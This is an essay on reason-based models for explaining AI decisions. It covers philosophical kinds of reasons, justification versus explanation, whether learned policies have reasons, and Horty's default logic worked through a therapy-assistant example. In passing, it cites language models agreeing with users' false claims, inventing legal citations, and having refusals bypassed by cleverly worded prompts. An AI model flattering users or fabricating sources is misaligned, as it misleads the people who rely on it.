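# Reason-based models for explaining AI decisions, compared with explanations of neural policies

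## What it means for a decision to be justified by reasons

A reason-based model is a computer model of decision-making that works from stated facts. Each fact counts for or against one or more of the options, and a set of rules resolves conflicts among the facts to reach a decision. Because the program uses these facts to decide, a record of the run can also serve as the explanation. A neural network trained on examples or by trial and error takes in a description of a situation and outputs an action, but nothing in between has the form of a consideration that a person could read and dispute. Anyone who wants to know why the network chose that action must work it out afterwards.

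Some early AI systems stored their chains of inference and recounted them when a user asked for a justification, as Langley (2019) notes in *Explainable, Normative, and Justified Agency*. Logic also dominated early work in machine ethics, the field concerned with how machines behave towards people. More recent work there uses reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error which actions earn the most numerical reward. In *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents*, Knoks and Slavkovik (2026) object that this work typically overlooks moral philosophy. They want to bring back some of it, particularly metanormative theory, which studies the concepts that morality shares with prudence and other domains in which actions can be right or wrong.

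Canada's Bill C-27 (2022) would have required the owner of an automated system to give the "reasons or principal factors that led to the prediction". In *Justifiability and AI*, Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026) doubt that anyone can do this for large neural models. The bill's wording also combines several things that philosophers distinguish.

### Kinds of reason

A *normative reason* is a fact that counts for or against an action, whether or not the agent notices it. A *motivating reason* is a consideration that the agent acted on. Most philosophers who write on the subject start from this pair, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016). A third term, *explanatory reason*, is useful for any fact that explains why the agent acted, including facts the agent never considered.

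Babic and colleagues describe a case in which the normative, motivating and explanatory reasons for an action differ. John suspects that he has caught a blood-borne disease. When the blood donation van makes its monthly visit to his university, he gives blood for the first time because he knows that the transfusion service will test it and tell him the result. His doctor could run the same test, but he can't be bothered to go. The risk to whoever receives the blood is a strong normative reason against donating, but it does not stop him. His motivating reason is that donating will get him the result with little effort. His laziness helps to explain why he chooses the van, but it is not something he considers in deciding. A motivating reason can also rest on a mistake. If the service did not test for this disease, John would still have donated because he expected a result, but there would have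 been no result to count in favour of donating.

Babic and colleagues use "explanatory" and "motivating" interchangeably. The two are worth distinguishing for machines, because many facts, such as an error in the training data, explain a network's output without being considerations of any kind.

Reasons also have several roles, which Knoks and Slavkovik take from the philosopher Daniel Whiting's book *The Range of Reasons* (2022). In their explanatory role, reasons explain why someone ought to act, may act or must act. (Explanatory reasons in the sense above instead explain why the person did act.) In their justificatory role, they support an action, and a person can cite them in its defence. In their guiding role, they influence conduct, as when one person points a reason out to another or someone considers a reason in their own deliberation. A designer who wants a program to decide for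 statable reasons wants the same facts to have both the guiding and justificatory roles, so that the operator can later cite the facts that guided the program.

### From single reasons to a verdict

A reason contributes to a verdict without settling it. Knoks and Slavkovik illustrate this with a stock example they credit to Peter Singer. Someone who has promised to meet a friend for dinner comes across a drowning child on the way. The danger to the child is a reason to stop, and the promise is a reason to go on. Overall, the person ought to save the child. They call "ought" an overall category, meaning that it reflects every relevant feature of the situation, whereas "is a reason for" is contributory.

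The promise is *defeated*, meaning that a stronger, conflicting reason has prevailed over it. Knoks and Slavkovik point out that the promise still explains why the person feels the need to apologise to the friend, even after doing the right thing.

An *undercutting* fact removes the force of a reason without favouring the opposite action. Suppose there is no child, and the friend phones in the afternoon to release the person from the promise. The promise no longer has any force, so the person would owe no apology for staying away. But the release is not a reason to stay away, and the dinner may still be worth going to for the company.

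Anyone who wants to dispute a decision needs to know whether a reason was outweighed or undercut. If another reason outweighed it, they can question whether that reason really was stronger. If a fact undercut it, they can question whether the fact is true (did the friend really call?) and whether it has the claimed effect. An explanation that reports only the winning reason doesn't show which of these questions applies.

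Explaining why an action is right is different from explaining why a fact counts as a reason for it. It is right overall to save the child because the child is in danger. Explaining why the danger counts in favour of acting requires a moral theory, and a utilitarian will appeal to consequences where a Kantian will appeal to dignity. Knoks and Slavkovik call this a division of labour and note that the first explanation is compatible with either theory. This is convenient for reason-based models, since people who disagree about the foundations of ethics can still agree on a list of reasons. It also limits what the model can explain. The record can show that the program treated danger to life as a reason to act, but the designers have to justify including that reason on the list.

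### The same act for good and bad reasons

In another example from Knoks and Slavkovik, which bears directly on AI, a person with some money to spare can buy a plane ticket or give the money to Doctors Without Borders. It is morally relevant that people are dying for lack of a doctor. Even if the organisation's doctors are 179 cm tall on average and most of them have brown eyes, those facts are morally irrelevant.

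Suppose one donor gives to a medical charity because people are dying, and another because most of its doctors have brown eyes. The money arrives and giving is the right act in both cases, but only the first donor has responded well to the situation. Philosophers call this property of a response *fittingness*, and a response that has it can be called "justified", "appropriate" or "warranted". A donor who gives to look good fails in the same way as the second donor.

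Nobody could tell the donors apart by watching them give, because they differ in what they would have done if the facts had been different. If the doctors had blue eyes, one would still give and the other would buy the ticket. An AI system that approves the right loans or stops for the right pedestrians raises the same difficulty, because it can make a long run of correct decisions by relying on a feature that merely accompanies the relevant one in the training data.

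"Justified" is ambiguous here. AI researchers tend to define a *justification* as an account of why a decision was good, which may or may not include how it was made. Knoks and Slavkovik quote a 2017 survey by Biran and Cotton that uses this definition. By that definition, the eye-colour donor's gift has a good justification because people were dying, even though the donor's own response was unjustified.

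### Whether a justification is enough

Babic and colleagues think that people subject to an automated decision need a justification for it, but not an explanation of how the system reached it. They draw a comparison with appeals in American federal courts. An appeals judge normally accepts the facts as the trial court found them and asks whether there were legal errors and whether the reasons in the opinion are sound. It does not matter whether she suspects that the trial judge, a former prosecutor, really decided out of sympathy with the police. Babic and colleagues argue that explanations of opaque systems are supposed to provide motivating reasons but fail to do so, whereas a justification has to provide only normative reasons, which people can supply by moral argument.

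Langley wants machines to be able to justify their actions as a person would. In his example, a driver rushes a friend with a ruptured appendix to hospital, running red lights and at one point driving on the pavement, and later explains that the friend's life mattered more than traffic law. Langley argues that a machine's explanation must give genuine insight into why it acted, and that a plausible rationalisation of an uninterpretable decision procedure is not enough. The agent therefore has to decide transparently. It must evaluate alternatives as it plans, store what it considered and why it preferred one option, retrieve the relevant part when asked, and put it in terms the questioner understands. Langley concludes that opaque policies learned from large training sets "will not suffice".

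An example in the same paper poses a problem for the appeal-court comparison. An algorithm ranks 100 patients who need a kidney. The top 50 are all white, in their fifties and in poor health, while the bottom 50 are all Black, in their twenties and in good health. Tom is ranked 57th. Babic and colleagues find it hard to see how anyone could justify his place, but they allow that someone might try if a coin toss had decided each position. The final list does not show whether a coin or the patients' race decided the positions, because that is a fact about how the ranking was produced. They similarly concede that the trial judge's motives become relevant if there is evidence of a bribe.

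So a justification that appeals to the fairness of a process needs some true account of that process. Their argument is stronger where outcomes matter most, such as whether a hospital treated the sickest patients first during a flu outbreak. Even then, as they say, a racial imbalance in who got treatment could mean that white patients were sicker, or that the test missed sickness more often in Black patients, and the justification holds only in the first case.

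### Three questions for an explanation

Evaluating an explanation of an AI decision requires checking separately whether the reasons are good, whether they produced the decision, and whether the person who receives the explanation can follow them.

An explanation can meet any two of the three requirements and fail the third. Babic and colleagues imagine a simple, open program for allocating organs that is fair except that it reduces a patient's chances by a tenth if the patient drives a red sports car. A statement of that rule would be accurate and easy to follow, but the reason would be terrible. If a hospital told Tom that his place reflected medical urgency when the program had relied on his postcode, the explanation would be clear and give a good reason, but it would be false. A printout of every number inside a neural network would contain whatever produced the decision, but in a form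 that no patient could use.

A *policy* is the function that maps an agent's situation to an action. In reinforcement learning it is usually written π, where π(*s*) is the action the agent takes in state *s*, and the learning algorithm looks for a policy that maximizes the expected total reward. An *opaque policy*, usually a neural network, is one whose grounds for a decision nobody can read from its parameters. A *post-hoc explanation* is one that a separate method produces after the decision. One common method fits a simple model that imitates the network in cases close to the one being explained. *Faithfulness* is the degree to which an explanation names what actually produced the decision.

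A reason-based model starts with an advantage in faithfulness because it records the steps that produce its decision. This advantage covers only the recorded steps. Some models may need a neural network for *grounding*, which means establishing from raw input whether a fact named in a reason holds. If a network has to determine from a scan whether a patient is in danger, for example, the record begins only after the network has produced its answer. A mistake by the network will then appear in the record as valid reasoning from a false premise.

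### Whether a learned policy has reasons at all

It seems harmless to speak of the reasons that produced a decision when designers have written those reasons into the program, but it is much less clear what "reasons" refers to when the policy is learned. In reinforcement learning, the obvious candidate is the reward. Knoks and Slavkovik examine it by asking which normative words apply to which part of such a system. They first suppose that the reward represents the agent's self-interest. The table gives their results.

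| Part of the system | Right or wrong | Good or bad | Fitting | A reason for or against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An action in a given state | Right if it belongs to the optimal policy | Good by its own reward, or by its place in the optimal policy | Fitting if it belongs to the optimal policy | Does not apply |
| A whole policy | Applies | Applies | Fitting if it maximises reward | Does not apply |
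| The reward signal | Does not apply | Applies | Does not apply | Applies, with difficulties |

An action can have a negative reward and still be a good part of a policy, as when a first move with a negative reward makes a large later reward possible. Reward cannot be equated with rightness or wrongness, because reward comes in degrees and rightness does not. Reasons also come in degrees, so one could try treating a negative reward for an action as a reason against it.

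Knoks and Slavkovik see two problems with treating the reward as a reason for an action. First, there are normally several reasons for and against an action, but the reward is a single number. This worries them less when an action can lead to several outcomes with different rewards, or when the reward counts as a reason for a whole policy. The second, more serious problem is that reasons come in different kinds, such as a promise and a physical injury, and we should not expect them to be mere numbers that can always be added up. Treating the reward as a measure of goodness raises the same problem. Smoking a cigarette is good in respect of pleasure and bad in respect of health, but a single reward allows things to be good in only one respect. Giving the system a separate moral reward does not solve this by itself, since there would still be only one kind of moral reason.

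The mapping also loses the distinction between rightness and fittingness. The donor example was meant to show that the two can differ, but in the table both depend on whether the action belongs to the optimal policy. A network that responds to people dying and a network that responds to eye colour would both count as choosing fittingly in every state where they pick the optimal action. The reward does not supply the distinction, so one has to look at states where the two features do not coincide, or inside the network.

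Part of this problem may be fixable. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues, whose work Knoks and Slavkovik discuss, give an agent several reward functions, one for each value, and rank the values. The agent maximises the reward for the top value, then turns to the next one down. This allows for different kinds of moral reason. The remaining objection is that the ranking never changes. If the child's welfare outranks the promise in one situation, it does so in all of them, but most philosophers think that the relative importance of two considerations depends on the situation.

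#### The argument that optimisers cannot respond to norms

Sarma (2026), in *Agency and Architectural Limits*, believes that no repair is possible for any system whose every step and output maximises some objective. The main target is language models trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback. In that method, people rank the model's outputs, a second model learns from the rankings to give each output a single score, and the language model is trained further to produce outputs that score well.

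Sarma sets two conditions for being governed by norms. The first is incommensurability, the ability to treat some boundaries as absolute, so that crossing them is impermissible and not just penalised. The second is apophatic responsiveness, the ability to stop when such a boundary is under threat, even if continuing has the highest expected value. Sarma argues that optimisation rules out both. Gradient descent improves a single number, so everything of value has to go into that number, and if accuracy is worth 100 points, the system will sacrifice it for 101 points of user satisfaction. A maximiser also cannot stop, because it registers a violation as a low score and moves to the next best option. Training a model to refuse harmful requests only adds another weight, which is why, in Sarma's view, a cleverly worded prompt can get round the refusal.

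This overlaps with the worry about rewards that can always be added up, but the inference from training to the trained system is weak. Using a single score to guide changes to the network during training does not imply that the finished network computes that score and trades values against each other whenever it produces an output. Natural selection also works on one quantity, reproductive success, and Sarma still counts human beings as agents who can hold to a boundary. The failures Sarma cites, such as models that agree with a user's false statements or invent legal citations, do show models failing to hold to boundaries. People fail at this too, and Sarma allows that their exercise of the capacity varies with expertise and mental load. Sarma also holds that outside observation can show that the required mechanism is absent but never that it is present, so it is hard to see what behaviour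 could count against the thesis.

Sarma says that ranking values, as ranked rewards do, does not escape the problem, because at some point the system stops pursuing the higher value and turns to the lower, and that point shows how much the higher value is worth relative to the lower. This is true of systems that stop when the higher value is good enough, but not of a strict ranking, in which no gain on the lower value can compensate for any loss on the higher. Knoks and Slavkovik object that the same design is too rigid, and that objection does apply to a strict ranking.

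It is also unclear how much of ordinary reasoning the two conditions capture. Langley's driver crosses one legal boundary after another for a good reason, and someone who treated promises as absolute would leave the child in the water. Sarma reasonably requires only that *some* boundaries be absolute, but responding to reasons mostly consists of weighing them, which an argument about absolute limits mostly doesn't address.

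A designer might put a separate component for normative reasoning around a learned policy, as in the GRACE system. Sarma replies that managing an instrument from outside does not turn it into an agent, and that the need for the separation confirms the thesis. This may be right about the learned component. But Sarma explicitly intends the conditions for agency to apply to institutions as well as to organisms and machines, and institutions are made of parts that would not meet those conditions individually. It is not obvious why a policy and the component that can halt it could not meet them as a whole.

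#### The case for ascribing reasons, and Graff's case against

The philosopher Eva Schmidt defends the view that AI systems sometimes have reasons. In *The Reasons of AI Systems*, Schmidt, Baum and colleagues argue that it can be fitting to explain a system's outputs by its practical reasons, starting from the premise that we use AI systems because they work so well for us. At Utrecht University's March 2026 workshop, *Opportunities and Limits of Artificial Moral Agents*, Schmidt added that such explanations can be faithful, "not mere convenient fictions".

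The premise might support the conclusion because a system that decides well over a wide range of cases is probably sensitive to the facts that make those decisions good, and an explanation citing those facts would then identify what drives the output. But the example of the eye-colour donor shows that success is evidence of this sensitivity only across cases where the relevant fact and the features that usually accompany it occur separately. A good record on familiar cases, where they occur together, doesn't show which of them the system depends on.

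In *Explainable AI Does not Provide Reason Explanations*, Joris Graff (2025) replies to an earlier version of the proposal by examining the two main families of views about motivating reasons. On causal or dispositional views, a reason explanation identifies states of the agent that brought the action about. Opaque models have causal states, but Graff finds it unclear how these could amount to the normative attitudes that motivating reasons involve, such as taking something to count in favour of an action. On interpretative views, a reason explanation shows the decision in a positive light from the decision-maker's own perspective. The explainer must then be able to say why the decision-maker regarded a given fact as a point in favour, which presupposes recognisable concerns and beliefs. Graff finds neither in opaque models. He recommends treating the output of explanation methods as causal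 explanation and warns that the language of reasons may lead users to rely on a system too much.

Graff goes further in his doctoral thesis of March 2026, *Decision-makers without Reasons*. He denies that present or foreseeable AI systems have moral reasons of any kind, because they do not share in our "form of life", an idea he takes from Wittgenstein. Utrecht University's *PhD defence Joris Graff* explains this in terms of a moral community whose members learn from each other and hold each other responsible. Graff then considers whether a system might still be "functionally moral", reacting to the morally important features of a situation without having reasons. He thinks we cannot trust a system to do this over a wide range of situations, because noticing those features is a skill that nobody has managed to write down. He thinks it may be feasible in limited domains, and part of the thesis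 develops a formal model for this purpose.

The argument from forms of life also applies to reason-based models. A program that derives its decisions from a written list of reasons is no more a member of the moral community than a neural network is. If Graff is right, the case for such programs must rest on their record and the control it gives people, and designers should not claim that the program has better reasons than a network. Graff has built a model of this type himself, so he evidently sees no conflict between building one and making this argument.

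The disagreement between Schmidt and colleagues and Graff depends largely on how demanding the notion of a motivating reason is. If a consideration only has to drive the output reliably, then some systems probably have motivating reasons, and tests can show which ones. If the agent must also take the consideration to be a point in favour, testing inputs and outputs can't settle whether it has motivating reasons. The demanding notion seems closer to what people mean when they ask a colleague for her reasons. The less demanding one is enough for checking faithfulness, which is a causal question that can be tested by changing the fact, holding the rest fixed, and seeing whether the decision changes.

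Research on the internals of neural networks already uses the word "reason" in a modest sense. Hornischer and Leitgeb (2025), in *Explaining Neural Networks with Reasons*, interpret individual neurons and groups of neurons as reasons for or against propositions. They report that intervening on a neuron according to this interpretation changes the model's output in the expected way. This is evidence about what produces an output, but it does not address Graff's doubt because it does not show that the network has concerns.

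Whatever the outcome of this dispute, we can still ask whether the reasons are good. Tom's need for a kidney is a reason for the transplant authority to move him up the list, even if nothing is a reason *for the program*, and it is the authority that has to answer to him. Baum, Mantel and colleagues, in *From responsibility to reason-giving explainable artificial intelligence*, likewise want explanations in terms of reasons so that the person who acts on a system's output can properly bear responsibility for the decision. A hospital that takes Graff's warning seriously can tell Tom that he was ranked lower because of a poor tissue match, if that is true, and that the hospital considers this a good reason, without claiming that the program does too.

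## Writing reasons as default rules and deriving a decision

A hospital that wants to tell Tom the real reasons for his place on the list needs a program that derives a decision from reasons in steps it can record. Default logic is one way to do this. Raymond Reiter devised it for rules that have exceptions, such as "birds fly", and the philosopher John Horty adapted it to reasons.

In *Developing Default Logic as a Theory of Reasons*, Horty observes that people who deliberate or defend a choice usually talk about reasons rather than deductive proofs or expected utilities. To explain how reasons support a conclusion, especially when they conflict, he treats each reason as the premise of a *default rule*. Such a rule links a fact to an action or belief that the fact supports, and it holds unless something interferes. *A logic for default deontic reasoning* (2025), which credits Horty with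 connecting default rules to norms, notes that standard logics of obligation have trouble with norms that depend on context or give way to more specific ones.

### Facts, rules and priorities

Horty's theory has three ingredients, which he writes as ⟨*W*, *D*, <⟩. *W* is a set of background facts. *D* is a set of default rules of the form *X* → *Y*, where *X* is the premise and *Y* the conclusion. The symbol < is a priority order on the rules, where δ < δ′ means that δ′ is stronger than δ. The order can be partial, which leaves some pairs of rules unranked. The rules and their order form a *reason theory*, which stays the same while the facts change between situations.

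In the example of the drowning child, one rule leads from "I promised to come to dinner" to "go to dinner", and a stronger rule leads from "a child is drowning" to "save the child". The facts must also include that the person can't do both, since logic alone doesn't rule that out.

In *Acting for the Right Reasons*, Baum, Dargasz and colleagues (2024) show that a decision can depend on which actions exclude each other. Their simulated agent carries a parcel over a narrow bridge. One rule supports waiting while somebody is on the bridge, because the agent would otherwise push them into the water, and a stronger rule supports rescuing anyone who is drowning. If the agent can do both, both rules hold. If the person on the bridge blocks the way to the drowning person, the agent adds to its facts that waiting and rescuing exclude each other, and only the rescue rule holds.

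### From rules to a decision

A *scenario* is any subset of the default rules, treated as the rules the agent might act on. Four terms describe the status of a rule δ relative to a scenario *S*. In the table, Prem(δ) is the rule's premise, Conc(δ) is its conclusion, Conc(*S*) is the set of conclusions of the rules in *S*, and ⊢ means "entails".

| Status of rule δ in scenario *S* | Condition |
|---|---|
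| Triggered | *W* ∪ Conc(*S*) ⊢ Prem(δ) |
| Conflicted | *W* ∪ Conc(*S*) ⊢ ¬Conc(δ) |
| Defeated | Some triggered rule δ′ has δ < δ′ and *W* ∪ {Conc(δ′)} ⊢ ¬Conc(δ) |
| Binding | Triggered, and neither conflicted nor defeated |

A rule is triggered if its premise holds, conflicted if the scenario already rules out its conclusion, and defeated if a stronger triggered rule supports something incompatible with it. A *proper scenario* contains exactly the rules that are binding in it and also meets a condition that excludes circular support. Without that condition, the rule "if you will call, call" could justify itself, because adding its conclusion to the scenario makes its premise true.

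A program can derive a decision as follows.

1. List the facts of the case, including which actions exclude each other.
2. Pick a scenario, meaning any subset of the rules.
3. Find every rule that is triggered by the facts and the scenario's conclusions.
4. Strike out the conflicted rules and the defeated rules.
5. Compare what remains with the scenario. If the two sets are identical and no rule depends on its own conclusion, the scenario is proper.
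6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 for every other subset.
7. Read the required actions off the conclusions of each proper scenario.

Some theories have no proper scenario. Horty's example has one rule that supports *A* unconditionally and a stronger rule that leads from *A* to not-*A*. Accepting the weaker rule triggers the stronger one, which defeats the weaker rule. But rejecting the weaker rule leaves nothing to trigger the stronger one, so the weaker rule is binding again. Horty suggests banning such cycles, generalising the definition, or accepting that some theories have no proper scenario.

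If every premise is a plain fact about the situation, the facts are consistent, and no rule undercuts another, then circular support and missing scenarios cannot arise. The same rules are triggered in every scenario, which reduces the procedure to two steps: removing the defeated rules, then finding every largest possible group of the remaining rules that can hold together.

### The therapy assistant

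Jahn, Muskalla and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Up with Normatively Monolithic Agency with GRACE*, apply Horty's theory to an imaginary language model that gives therapy. It has three rules:

- **Privacy:** if information about the patient is sensitive, protect it.
- **Wish:** if the patient expresses an explicit wish, follow it.
- **Harm:** if harm is foreseeable, report it.

Wish and Harm each outrank Privacy, but neither outranks the other. (Harm joins the list only after a supervisor objects that the assistant did nothing about an earlier threat of self-harm.)

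A patient now writes that he is going to the park to hurt himself, and asks the assistant not to intervene. The message triggers all three rules because his location is sensitive, he has expressed a wish, and the harm is foreseeable. An effective report of the danger would disclose his location and go against his wish. Three rules give eight scenarios to check.

| Scenario | Rules binding in it | Proper? |
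|---|---|---|
| No rules | Wish, Harm | No |
| Privacy | Wish | No |
| Wish | Wish | Yes |
| Harm | Harm | Yes |
| Privacy, Wish | Wish | No |
| Privacy, Harm | None | No |
| Wish, Harm | None | No |
| All three | None | No |

Harm defeats Privacy in every row, because Harm is triggered and stronger, and reporting is incompatible with keeping the location secret. Without a ranking between them, neither Wish nor Harm can defeat the other. In the last three rows the scenario contradicts the facts, and since a contradiction entails everything, every rule counts as conflicted. Two proper scenarios remain, so the assistant may either follow the wish or report the danger. Jahn and colleagues get the same result.

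### Should a rule that nobody follows still defeat others?

Privacy is missing from both proper scenarios. This makes sense if the assistant reports, since reporting requires it to disclose the patient's location. But if it follows the patient's wish and reports nothing, it has no need to disclose his location. Horty's definition still counts Privacy as defeated, because Harm only has to be triggered to defeat it, and the danger triggers Harm whatever the assistant does. The derivation would therefore allow the assistant to leave the patient alone in the park and still sell his location to an advertiser.

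Jahn and colleagues note that protecting the location is compatible with following the wish, but they leave it out of their list of permitted courses. It would be left out even without the tie between Wish and Harm. If the designers ranked Wish above Harm, the only proper scenario would be to follow the wish. Wish would defeat Harm, but Harm would still defeat Privacy.

In his slides, Horty leaves the background facts out of the condition for defeat, so the stronger rule's conclusion must contradict the weaker one's by itself. Taken literally, this condition solves the problem, since "report the danger" doesn't logically contradict "protect the location", but it also makes the priority useless. If the patient announced his plan without asking to be left alone, the assistant could choose either reporting or secrecy, even though Harm outranks Privacy.

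A better repair is to let a rule defeat others only if it is undefeated. *On resolving conflicts between arguments* (2022) uses such a condition. A rule is defeated only if a set of applicable, undefeated rules together contradicts it and it is not preferred to any rule in that set. In the therapy example, this gives the two expected courses of action: follow the wish and protect the location, or report the danger.

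Another approach is to apply the rules one at a time, strongest first. *Complexity of Prioritized Default Logics* (2011) describes a version by Gerhard Brewka, which breaks ties by trying each ranking compatible with the priorities. This also protects the location when the assistant follows the wish, but it can go wrong when one rule triggers another. Suppose a hospital has three rules, from weakest to strongest: give anxious patients a sedative, discharge patients today if their beds are needed, and keep sedated patients overnight. A patient is anxious and her bed is needed. Nobody has sedated her yet, so the strongest rule doesn't apply and the program decides to discharge her. It then decides to sedate her, but by then the strongest rule can no longer keep her overnight. Horty's definition correctly keeps her overnight, and so does the condition that only undefeated rules can defeat others.

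There is also a case for Horty's simple definition. Suppose a shop has three rules, from weakest to strongest: customers get a full refund, refunds on sale goods are less than half the price, and refunds on faulty goods are at least half the price. A customer returns a faulty item bought in a sale. The third rule defeats the second. If only undefeated rules can defeat others, the first rule applies again (logicians call this *reinstatement*) and she gets a full refund. This seems too generous. Under Horty's definition, she is only guaranteed at least half.

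But the shop can express this more directly. It presumably means that the full-refund policy doesn't extend to sale goods. That is a claim about undercutting, which Horty's theory handles with a separate device. A designer can add an undercutting rule wherever a weaker rule should stay excluded. This seems better than letting every reason that nobody acts on keep cancelling others, so the definition should change. *Reasons as Defaults*, Thomason's (2012) review of Horty's book of the same name, describes the book's initial definition as provisional.

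The designers should also rewrite the privacy rule. Even under the revised definition, Privacy no longer applies when the assistant reports, so nothing limits whom it may tell. A rule against disclosing the location to anyone except the emergency services would not conflict with reporting and would apply whatever the assistant decided.

### Reading off the explanation

Suppose first that the patient announces his plan without asking the assistant to stay out of it. The message triggers only Privacy and Harm, and the one proper scenario is to report. The record of the derivation contains everything needed for an explanation:

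- the reason that prevailed, which is that the patient is likely to harm himself;
- the defeated reason, which is that his location is private;
- the priority used, which is that Harm outranks Privacy;
- the fact that made the two rules conflict, which is that an effective report discloses his location.

A program could turn this into a sentence: "I reported the danger because you were likely to harm yourself, and although your location is private, preventing harm takes priority over privacy." The defeated reason belongs in the explanation because it is still a reason under Horty's account, which identifies reasons with the premises of all triggered rules, whether or not those rules prevail. This fits the earlier point that the person who misses dinner still owes an apology.

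The patient may also ask why the assistant didn't do something else. The answer depends on what happened to the rule that supported the alternative.

| What happened to the rule for the other action | Answer to "why not?" | What the person can dispute |
|---|---|---|
| There is no such rule | The system recognises no reason for that action | Whether the list of reasons is complete |
| The rule was not triggered | The fact it depends on did not hold | The fact |
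| Another rule undercut it | The reason had no force in this case | The undercutting fact or its effect |
| A stronger rule defeated it | Another reason took priority | The priority, or whether the actions really exclude each other |
| It was conflicted but not defeated | The other action was also permitted | How the system chose |

The definition of defeat affects the quality of these answers. Suppose the assistant follows the patient's wish, reports nothing, and is careless with his location. Under the simple definition, the recorded reason for not protecting his location is that preventing harm took priority, even though the assistant did nothing to prevent harm. That reason is faithful to the derivation, since it identifies the step that removed the privacy rule, but it is a bad justification.

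The last row of the table is the most awkward for a designer, because the assistant could respond to the original message by either reporting or following the patient's wish. If it reports, a patient who finds an ambulance waiting for him in the park will want to know why. The derivation can show that reporting was permitted and that ignoring his wish broke no priority, but not why the assistant chose to report. In GRACE that choice falls to the underlying agent, usually a neural network, which may consider the chance that an intervention will succeed or its own aim of giving good therapy. Baum and colleagues instead have their agent pick a proper scenario at random. A random choice is easy to explain truthfully, but few patients would accept it as a way of deciding whether to call for help.

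### Rules that undercut other rules

To represent undercutting, Horty changes the theory in only two ways. Rules can now have conclusions of the form Out(δ), meaning that rule δ is out of play, and a rule that is out of play can't be triggered even if its premise is true.

He illustrates this with an object that looks red. Its appearance is a reason to believe that it is red. If a reliable friend says that it isn't, and the rule for trusting the friend is stronger, the friend's word defeats the appearance, and the conclusion is that the object is not red. If instead the observer has taken a drug that makes everything look red, the appearance no longer counts as a reason, and no conclusion about the colour follows. An antidote to the drug can stop the undercutting rule from applying, so that the appearance counts as a reason again.

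The same device works for practical reasons. Horty simplifies an example from the philosopher Joseph Raz, in which Colin is deciding whether to send his son to a private school. The school offers a good education, but sending him there would undermine support for public education. Colin has promised to consider only his son's interests. The promise excludes every reason unconnected with his son's welfare, which leaves the case for the private school unopposed, but it does not itself favour either school.

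The designers of the therapy assistant might similarly decide that a wish expressed in an acute crisis does not count as a reason. If they add a rule that excludes Wish in a crisis, reporting becomes the only proper scenario. This explains the decision differently from ranking Harm above Wish. A patient could challenge the ranking by arguing that his autonomy matters more, whereas he could challenge the exclusion by arguing that he had been calm.

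Several philosophers, and Horty himself in earlier work, have treated an undercut reason as one whose weight has fallen to nothing or below some threshold. Horty now points out that on this view, undercutting a rule must also undercut every weaker rule, which is only sometimes right. Suppose a captain orders a soldier to do something, a major orders him not to, and a colonel tells him to ignore the major. The captain's order stands, even though it was weaker than the major's. But suppose one mathematician claims to have proved a conjecture, a more reliable one claims to have refuted it, and a third, more reliable still, says the second is too unreliable to trust. It would be odd to go on trusting the first. Horty's theory handles the soldier's case without changes, and for the mathematicians he adds a statement that whatever is weaker than an excluded rule is excluded too.

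Horty and the philosopher John Pollock also disagree about whether a weak rule can undercut a stronger one. Horty allows it, while Pollock held that a belief that is unjustified at one standard of justification must be unjustified at every higher standard. Horty's counterexample is the jailhouse informant. In one possible version, the informant says that a good witness is lying. A court with a low standard of evidence hears the informant and disregards the witness. A court with a higher standard refuses to hear the informant, so it believes the witness and reaches a conclusion that the first court did not. Similarly, raising a program's threshold for accepting reasons to make it more cautious could lead it to new conclusions. Where weak rules should not be able to undercut strong ones, as in an army, Horty tentatively suggests writing the protection into the stronger rule.

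### What the agent ought to do when several scenarios survive

Horty's standard example of an unresolved conflict is Richard Nixon, who was both a Quaker and a Republican. The default rule about Quakers supports the conclusion that Nixon was a pacifist, and the rule about Republicans supports the opposite. Neither rule has priority, so there are two proper scenarios, one for each conclusion. Believing both conclusions would be absurd, but it is less clear that accepting two conflicting obligations would be, and Horty (2012) develops a separate logic for each of two readings of "ought".

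- On the **conflict account**, an agent ought to do whatever *some* proper scenario supports. The therapy assistant ought to report, and it also ought to follow the wish, so whatever it does it will fail to do something that it ought to have done.
- On the **disjunctive account**, an agent ought to do only what *every* proper scenario supports. It is then not the case that the assistant ought to report, or that it ought to follow the wish, but it ought to do one or the other.

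The disjunctive account still excludes some actions, such as phoning the patient's drinking companions and asking them to drag him out of the park. This would interfere with his plan without reporting the danger to anyone who could properly help. Baum and colleagues prefer the disjunctive account, but the conflict account better explains why an assistant that respects the patient's wish is answerable if he is badly hurt. Thomason reports that Horty considers both accounts viable.

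Allowing conflicting obligations can lead to what Giordani, in *Reason-based Deontic Logic*, calls explosion. Suppose the assistant has a reason to report and a reason not to. If a reason to do something is also a reason to do whatever it entails, the assistant has a reason to report or order a pizza. It can satisfy that disjunction without reporting, by ordering a pizza. So if reasons for compatible things can be combined, this reason and the reason not to report together give the assistant a reason to order a pizza. The same argument gives it a reason to do almost anything. Giordani blocks the argument by letting reasons combine only if they were not derived from other reasons by entailment. Horty's theory blocks it because conclusions can be combined only within a single scenario, and no proper scenario contains both reporting and not reporting.

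The disjunctive account has its own problem when every scenario supports the same conclusion but on incompatible grounds. Horty imagines a man whose elderly parents each have half a million dollars. He wants to put a deposit on a yacht, but he will lose the deposit if he can't pay the rest. His brother says that their father is leaving his money to the brother and their mother is leaving hers to the man. His sister says that their mother is leaving her money to the sister and their father is leaving his to the man. Both siblings are usually reliable, and if either is right, he will inherit half a million. But it would be rash to pay the deposit, since the siblings contradict each other and both could be wrong.

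Other conclusions of this sort seem fine. In an example from Henry Prakken, someone was born in Holland but has a Norwegian name, and we conclude that he skates, because he must be Dutch or Norwegian. Horty thinks the inference is safe only if one of the scenarios must be entirely right. He leaves open how to distinguish the two kinds of case in general.

Actions may be easier in this respect than beliefs. If the therapy assistant has to open the patient's file whether it reports the danger or records his wish, it should open the file. It will do one of the two, so it can make sure that one of the scenarios comes true, which the man with the yacht can't do. An explanation should still give both grounds, because neither alone is the reason for opening the file.

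Thomason doubts that either reading is enough for an agent that has to plan. The actions common to several good plans may not form a plan, and choosing arbitrarily ignores that some plans are better than others. He thinks the agent needs room for a reasoned choice. GRACE leaves room for a choice but does not record the reasons for it. To make that choice explainable too, the designers have to add rules or priorities that resolve the conflict.

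### Where the priorities come from

Horty lists several grounds for ranking one rule above another. One rule may be more specific, as "penguins don't fly" is more specific than "birds fly". Its source may be more reliable or have more authority, or the agent may have worked out that it should rank higher. Ethical rules often can't be ranked on these grounds. Neither the privacy rule nor the harm rule is clearly more specific or reliable than the other, so somebody has to make a moral judgment about which ranks higher and write it down.

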